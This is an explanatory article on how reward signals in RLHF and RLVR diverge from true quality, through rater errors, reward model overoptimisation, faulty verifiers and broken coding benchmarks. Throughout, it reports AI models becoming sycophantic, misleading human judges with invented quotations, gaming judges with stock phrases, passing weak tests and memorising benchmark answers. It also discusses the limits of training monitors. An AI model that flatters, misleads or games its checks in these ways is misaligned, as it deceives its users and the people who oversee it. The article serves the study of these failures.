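An answer's reward can differ from its quality, partly because raters misjudge it. Raters usually have little time, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed responses that sounded assertive.

The choice of raters also matters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three public collections of comparisons agreed with the user. They then measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. When a user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, raters in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, preferred the more agreeable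 response by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study their differing values, raters preferred the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. The collections also contain different responses and gave raters different tasks, so the choice of raters may not explain the whole difference.

A reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. One with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), fitted to comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, predicted the preferred response about 72% of the time. More comparisons can improve this figure but, like more labels for a classifier, they don't correct people's mistakes.

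### Goodhart's law and the best of 100 responses

Goodhart's law states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to 1996.

The law has a simple statistical form. Suppose a developer draws 100 responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling. Suppose also that a response's true quality, $X$, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that its score is $X+Z$, where $Z$ is an independent error with the same distribution.

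If the developer could see true quality, the best of the 100 responses would average 2.5. The scores are more spread out than quality, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the highest score averages about 3.5. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,s=\frac{s}{2}$$

The chosen response therefore has an average quality of about 1.8, which is half its score, and the other half is error. It is still much better than a typical response. Choosing from 10,000 responses raises the average quality to 2.7, so with errors of this kind, stronger selection keeps improving quality, though by less than it raises the score.

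Errors with *heavy tails*, where very large errors are fairly common, can remove the gain. Suppose one error in 10 exceeds 10, one in 100 exceeds 100, one in 1,000 exceeds 1,000, and so on. Among 100 responses, the largest error will usually be near 100 or above it, and well ahead of the second largest. True quality varies only between about −2.5 and 2.5, so the developer almost always picks the response with the largest error. Because errors are unrelated to quality, the average quality of that response is close to that of one chosen at random. Drawing more responses raises the winning score but does not improve quality.

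A reward model can make errors this large on responses unlike any that raters compared. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length far beyond the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

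### Measuring when true reward starts to fall

Measuring this effect with real raters would have taken too many judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the raters with an existing reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they treated as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

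As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas described the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, fitted to the data, describe how quickly the gold score improves at first and how quickly the improvement wears off. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 responses per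 prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't fully explain the fall in the gold score, since they would only slow its improvement. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses that had drifted away from those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models were less affected, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not measurably raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, although the team warned that this could depend on their settings.

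The experiment measures only the last of the three gaps, between the labels and the model fitted to them. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so they could not contain the errors that a human rater makes when misled. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the results might also not carry over to people because reward models resemble one another.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons to the formula, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to do cleanly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they fitted models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to as many as 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain was roughly proportional to

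$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The logarithm comes from the selection problem above. Responses that nobody compared are of average quality as far as the developer knows, so the most that $M$ comparisons can do is identify the best of the responses they cover, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies at most $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean.

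By this formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter and justifies raising $K$ by only 4.6. The formula fitted the experiments closely, but it describes the best gain available, and a developer who keeps optimising after reaching that maximum can still lose some of the gain.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

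Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the responses the language model currently writes and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that $k$ rounds of this would add $\beta d\ln k$ to the gold score, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated refitting slows the decline, with smaller gains each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a method that treats a new response's score as less certain if the response only weakly resembles those in the comparisons.

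### Sycophancy in chatbots and in raters' choices

These remedies bring the reward closer to what raters would choose, so they can't correct a fault that raters favour. *Sycophancy*, agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, may be such a fault. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked. When the researchers replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

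To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's collection and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Raters favoured truthful responses, but agreement with the user's views was also consistently among the best predictors of their choices. No single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

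The team also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. The team then told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses for each misconception, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were sycophantic. That share would have been about 25% if a truthful response had been selected whenever there was one.

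Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but best-of-$n$ sampling from another model reduced two of them. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so raters' choices in that stage cannot have been the only cause.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that human preferences play a smaller part in making models agreeable than many researchers had assumed. In Anthropic's preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time; in the remaining cases, the two were equally agreeable. The difference was smaller in the other two datasets, and was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But even a small preference can be harmful, because strong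 optimisation can amplify it into a habit of agreeing. The researchers also point out that a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general from examples where the user was right.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The table gives sycophancy scores after training on example responses and then after training on preferences.

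| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53% → 48% | 61% → 64% | 51% → 45% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinions | 92% → 92% | 80% → 82% | 85% → 92% |
| Affirms the user when giving personal advice | 77% → 74% | 84% → 88% | 75% → 74% |

Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly comes from the earlier stages, and so from developers' choice of training text. That seems right for these models, but human approval may still contribute to those earlier stages. Developers often take example responses from existing chatbots, and if raters had already shaped those chatbots, their preferences could influence the new model before its own preference training.

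Sycophancy also depends on the information a chatbot is given about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement from a model. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the message raised such agreement by 7 percentage points, without further training.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

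ChatGPT's reward combined several signals, including whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

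OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before its release, but none measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. Users' approval had helped to train the model, so their approval in the trial was poor evidence that the training had gone well. A test set has the same weakness if it contains the same wrong labels as the training data. The testers' unease was better evidence, because they were comparing the model with a written description of how it should behave.

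### Approval that rises without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can teach a model to convince people of wrong answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to judge whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to check it. The researchers had reliable answers for both tasks, so they could compare approval with correctness before and after RLHF. A false positive here is a wrong response that a person accepts.

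| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | Earlier judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

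Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute much of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the story questions were not given the story, so those models could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The language model was given only the opening, which by GPT-4o's estimate lacked the information needed for at least 86% of the questions. It could do little more than guess an answer and argue for it persuasively.

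Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full story and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human judges, so nobody knows whether the retrained model's remaining wrong answers would have been more convincing.

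The story results are therefore good evidence of what happens when a reward cannot detect correctness and the model cannot achieve it, but weak evidence about RLHF in general. The programming result is less compromised, even though about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. The reward was designed to imitate the quick checks that people make, and it agreed with human judgements almost as well as people agreed with one another. A model trained to pass two easy tests learned to pass easy tests, including new ones, but did not write correct programs more often. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, and the trained model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

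### Where preference is the right target

A defender of RLHF can reply that for much of what chatbots do, people's preferences are the intended target. If a user prefers a short, informal email, then that email is better for that user, and no further fact could make the preference wrong. The same goes for how warm a reply should be or which of two summaries is more useful. Agreement is also not a fault in itself, since raters who prefer a response that confirms a valid claim are rewarding the right thing.

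Even for tone, it matters whose preferences are collected and when. Raters are usually not the people who will use the chatbot. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI said that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who is furious with a colleague may give a thumbs-up to a reply that shares the anger, then regret the next day that nobody told them to wait.

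The reply fails when a response makes a claim that could be false or recommends something whose effects come later. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together wants a correct answer, and would withdraw their approval of a reassuring one on learning that it was wrong. A rater who likes the tone of an email has no such reason to change their mind. Approval of the medical answer is therefore a proxy for its accuracy, just as an expert's approval of a recipe that nobody has tasted is a proxy for how the dish tastes.

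A single response contains both tone and facts, and the rater gives one verdict on the whole, so developers can't simply use preferences for tone and something else for facts. Suppose a user states a misconception, and raters compare a blunt correction with a friendly response that agrees. If 40% of raters check the claim and choose the correction, while 90% of the others choose the friendly response, raters prefer the wrong response in 54% of comparisons. Its fitted reward is only 0.16 higher, but with a $\lambda$ of 0.1, a language model that was equally likely to give either response before training will give the wrong one 83% of the time afterward.

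A separate reward for correctness could offset this if its weight were large enough. To supply one, developers need a way to check whether the claim is true without relying on how convincing the response sounds to a rater.

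## Automatic checkers for mathematics and code

For a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program can often supply the separate reward for correctness. Developers give a language model problems that come with an answer key, a set of tests or a formal statement to prove, and they reward each response that passes the check. This method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), and the program or model that checks the responses is called the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers' errors, reports that most open reasoning models, which are freely available and work through a problem at length before answering, now rely on RLVR.

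Rewards from automatic checkers are cheap, need no human raters, and are considered hard to cheat. But checkers make mistakes, and studies seem to disagree about how much those mistakes harm training. In some studies, a model learns almost as well when the rewards for 40% of the questions are wrong, while in others a single flaw in the checker destroys the model's accuracy.

### Comparing each response with its group

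A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives response $i$ a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The computer calculates how far each reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

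For a group of $G$ responses, the third step gives each one a score, called its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two responses in eight pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If six pass, each passing response gets only 0.58, so a success counts for more on a problem that the model usually fails. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

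The formula uses only the verdicts, so a wrong program that passes the tests gets the same value, 1.73, as a correct one. Training then makes both programs more likely.

### What each verifier checks

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the answer key. It ignores the working, so it accepts a right answer reached by invalid steps. Its most common mistake is to reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. At least 99% of the mathematical answers these checkers accept are right. How many correct answers a checker accepts depends heavily on its settings. In one audit, four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically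 identical to the key. The key can also be wrong. One group of researchers found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They cannot cover every input, so they tend to accept programs that fail on other inputs. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. When researchers gave it about 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 29%. Tests written by a language model often reject correct programs. In one attempt to repair weak tests, 61.9% of a model's new tests wrongly rejected the reference solution.

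A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. This shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original problem. For example, someone translating the problem might accidentally assume a number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so any claim about it has a valid proof. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, 398 of them proven mechanically. The flaws included statements with contradictory assumptions, which inflate scores, and unprovable statements, which lower them.

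When no rule can compare two answers, developers often use another language model as the judge. These judges tend to accept responses too readily, and some accept responses that contain no answer. In one set of tests, GPT-4o accepted an average of 14.6% of such responses and Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6%. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they make the same mistakes. Nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, which violates the independence assumption in Dawid and Skene's method.

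### Faulty tests in two coding benchmarks

Developers also use verifiers to compare finished models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and its own fix has to pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after expert engineers filtered out tasks with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

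OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of these tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests passed only solutions with specific details that the task did not require. For example, one set of tests imported a function whose name does not appear in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described, as in one task that described a single bug but had tests covering three.

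The auditors chose tasks that a strong model had failed, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were sound, the rate would be about 16%. The audit also mostly found tests that reject correct work, because a task whose tests accept a wrong repair looks solved and would rarely have been reviewed. Gupta and Joshi cite another audit that searched directly for such tests and found a wrong repair that passed on 28.5% of the tasks it sampled.

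OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, so those tasks had been in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's working included information about the parameter from the project's later history. A model that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that rejects most correct solutions, so the benchmark was partly measuring memorization.

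OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks, while a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The faults again included overly strict tests and missing requirements, but also tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of all public tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

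OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to weak tests, and others to memory or copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied existing solutions.

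### How much of the signal random errors leave

The effect of random errors on training depends on a simple quantity. Let $a$ be the false positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the false negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. On average, a correct response earns $1-b$ and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is the *signal factor*, which statisticians call Youden's index:

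$$J=1-a-b$$

If a share $p$ of the model's responses to a problem are correct, the group's average reward is $p(1-b)+(1-p)a$, or $a+Jp$. Subtracting this average from each expected reward gives

$$\text{correct: } J(1-p)\qquad\text{wrong: } -Jp$$

A perfect verifier would give $1-p$ and $-p$. Random errors therefore multiply both values by $J$, which leaves the direction of training unchanged as long as $J$ is positive.

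With a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, correct responses earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, $J$, is 0.7. If half the responses are correct, the correct ones earn 0.35 more than the group average, compared with 0.5 under a perfect checker. The model learns at about 70% of the normal speed, so it needs roughly 1.4 times as many steps. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the 0.7 factor somewhat, for example lowering it to about 0.56 on a problem that the model solves one time in ten.

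The error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected give these values:

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model for mathematics (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The first two rows come from the same set of mathematics problems, MATH-500, and the third from other data.

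*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, over a whole training run, wrong responses die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong responses. Noise that leaves $J$ positive mainly changes how long learning takes. Experiments support this. When researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, $J$ was only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, which makes $J$ zero, the model learned nothing.

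Slower learning leaves the model worse off if training stops after a fixed number of steps. With a KL penalty, the loss can persist however long training continues, because the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, as in RLHF, with the average reward as $r$. If the model starts with 10% correct responses and $\lambda$ is 0.2, it ends with 94% correct under a perfect verifier and 79% under one with a $J$ of 0.7. In one study with both a fixed budget and a KL penalty, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

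The formula leaves out other factors that matter. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. In a programming experiment, the model scored 20.8 without reward errors. With $J$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

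### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

The derivation of $J$ assumes that a verifier is as likely to accept one wrong response as another. If the verifier's errors are systematic, the model can learn to produce the feature that triggers them, and the error rate at the start of training is then a poor predictor of the error rate at the end.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by adding chosen errors to a reliable checker for arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that without the added errors, the trained model answered 85.6% of the problems correctly. When the checker also accepted any response that contained one particular word, accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it accepted any response with a certain stock opening, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A third error worked only half the time, and the feature that triggered it did not spread because responses with it earned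 too little extra reward.

In these experiments, the damage depended on how much extra reward the feature earned, multiplied by how often the model produced it before training. A model can exploit a verifier's error only if some of its outputs trigger that error, but those outputs can be so rare at first that the error has almost no effect on the verifier's measured accuracy.

Judges have the same weakness even when nobody has planted it. In one experiment, 94% of a trained model's outputs became a stock opening phrase that its judge tended to accept. With another judge, five out of ten training runs collapsed, mostly to responses that contained no answer. The judge in the table above has a $J$ nearly as high as that of the reward model listed below it, but its many false positives could be much more dangerous if a model can learn to trigger them.

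In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between reward and correctness throughout training. Their models had to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked a request, and a program could list exactly which facts had decided each case. One verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. When models were trained with this verifier, the reward ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight facts when only three had decided the case. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

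In the same experiments, random mistakes in reading the explanations only weakened learning. A verifier that checked only the final decision gave almost every group identical rewards, because the model nearly always got the decision right. As a result, 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. These results come from small models on one unusual task. Arunkumar and colleagues found the same pattern of failures in repeat runs with other settings, though the size of the damage varied.

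Wrong answer keys fall between these cases. In one study that found noisy data destructive, researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. These errors reward mistakes the model already tends to make, so they are not random. But a wrong answer to one problem is seldom rewarded on another, so the model has no general trick to learn. Studies that found noise harmless mostly used random reversals, so the two conclusions do not conflict.

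### Training on leaky tests

Researchers deliberately introduced many of the errors in these experiments, but real test suites contain unintended ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of the same small programming model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. One version got its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a later set of about 105 per task. Zhang trained each version five times for 400 steps and scored both on new tasks, using the larger kind of test set.

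The version trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward but was no more accurate on the new tasks. Its accuracy was 0.20 points lower than the other version's, a difference that could easily be chance, and the analysis suggests it is unlikely to be more than 0.75 points worse. Both versions improved on the untrained model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks.

Wrong programs that the tests accepted made up a roughly constant share of the rewarded programs throughout training, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. Harm would have been likely if the model had learned to write more of these programs. Zhang could also predict where they would occur by taking 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On the tasks this flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were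 false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests why some accepted errors spread and others don't. In theory, training that maximises reward under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a problem by the same factor, so if 10% of the accepted responses are wrong at the start, 10% are wrong at the end. Real training departs from this because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. A wrong answer becomes more likely on other problems each time a verifier accepts it, and less likely each time a verifier rejects it.

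They tested the idea on a tiny model that learned 64 multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong number, so the false positive rate stayed the same while the number of problems sharing a wrong number varied. When each problem had its own wrong number, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong number, that share averaged 16% and true accuracy averaged 84%.

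Runs varied widely around the average of 16%, and at higher learning rates even errors confined to one problem could spread. But errors shared by more problems led to worse results at every learning rate at which training was stable. This fits the other results, since a stock phrase can work on every problem that a judge sees, while a wrong program that passes three weak tests usually works only on its own task. Li and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. Two repairs to a verifier that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, so the first errors to fix are those that a model makes on many problems.

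Zhang's result also covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might learn something from the original tests that these did not.

### Gains from random rewards

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards should not have helped, because a verifier that accepts responses by tossing a coin has false positive and false negative rates of 50%, which makes $J$ zero. Llama and OLMo2 models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gain was much smaller on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

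Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. The researchers who found the effect attribute it to clipping, a common safeguard that stops an update from changing any probability by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a word with a 2% probability can rise only to 2.4%, while a word at 90% would reach 100% before hitting its limit. Clipping can therefore strengthen a model's existing tendencies even if the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to work through problems in the style of a computer program, which helped it answer these questions.

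Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculates that clipping is too weak to explain the effect. It also finds gains in some models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to those models' existing strength.

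The studies used different models and settings, and the question remains open. In all three accounts, though, random rewards bring out something the model could already do. This makes much of the evidence on verifiers harder to interpret, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Improvement on MATH-500 under a faulty verifier does not show that the fault is harmless, unless a similar model trained on random rewards improves less.

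### Why a training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that watching the training is not enough to detect accepted errors. This holds even if developers can see everything that training produces, including every problem, response and verdict, and every change to the model.

Consider two possible situations with the same verifier. In one, every response that the verifier accepts is correct. In the other, some accepted responses are wrong. Start the same model in both, with the same random choices:

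1. Before training, the two records are identical.
2. If the records are identical up to some step, the model draws the same problem and writes the same response. The verifier returns the same verdict, and the computer makes the same update. The records are therefore still identical after that step.
3. By induction, they remain identical throughout training.

A monitor that has access only to the record must reach the same conclusion in both situations, so it either raises a false alarm in the situation without errors or misses the errors in the other. When training involves chance, an alarm that goes off in 30% of runs with accepted errors also goes off in 30% of runs without them.

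Suppose, for example, that the tests for a sorting program include no lists with repeated items, and that some accepted programs delete repeats. Those programs are wrong only if the designer wanted the repeats kept. The designer's wish affects neither the verdicts nor the updates, so the record doesn't show it.

Moya and colleagues extend the argument to monitors and automatic adjustments. Even with the information that errors exist, a monitor cannot be guaranteed to identify them, because for any accepted response, some situation consistent with the record makes the monitor wrong at least half the time. Nor can any automatic adjustment based on the record be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. If an adjustment does so in one situation, it does the opposite in the situation where the right and wrong responses are swapped. A KL penalty therefore cannot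 provide this guarantee either.

The proof assumes that the verifier and the problems stay the same during training and that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Dropping the last assumption does not help the monitor, since it only adds more situations to tell apart. The important restriction is that the verdicts are the monitor's only information about correctness. A programmer who knows what sorting is for can rule out some of the situations by reading the sorting programs, and so can a capable language model. Reading responses can therefore still be useful, but a monitor can guarantee detection only by using knowledge from outside the record.

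In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and Legg studied a related problem, in which the reward a learner sees may be false in some states, for example because of a faulty sensor. Gupta and Joshi cite their finding that a few such states can be enough to bring the learner close to the worst possible result. The learner seeks out falsely high rewards, just as a language model learns to use a judge's favourite phrase. Everitt and colleagues ask how badly the learner can do, whereas Moya and colleagues ask what an observer with the complete record can know. Both conclude that guarantees require some assumption or information about the true reward beyond the reward the learner receives.

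### What audits add

Moya and colleagues use the term *audit* for a check that reveals whether a particular accepted response is correct. Each audit rules out every situation inconsistent with its result. A modest number of audits is enough to detect common errors. If 5% of accepted responses are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000.

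Audits can also correct the training. Moya and colleagues calculate the adjustment that would make the audited errors less likely, then remove any part of it that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate is rising. Accepted responses are either correct or wrong, so an adjustment that lowers the share of wrong ones without changing the total must raise the share of correct ones by the same amount. The correction works if it outweighs the verifier's pressure towards the errors and if the audited errors are similar enough to the other errors.

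They tried it on a small language model that replaced digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only part of each answer. Before RLVR, they had trained the model on a mixture of examples, 30% of them correct and 30% wrong but acceptable to the verifier. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new problems, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited one in four. The mixture made the errors unusually easy to learn, and the audits were always right, so errors in a real task could be harder to correct.

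In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, occasional use of a reliable checker helped less. Gupta and Joshi report that when it was used at every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it at half the steps. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded.

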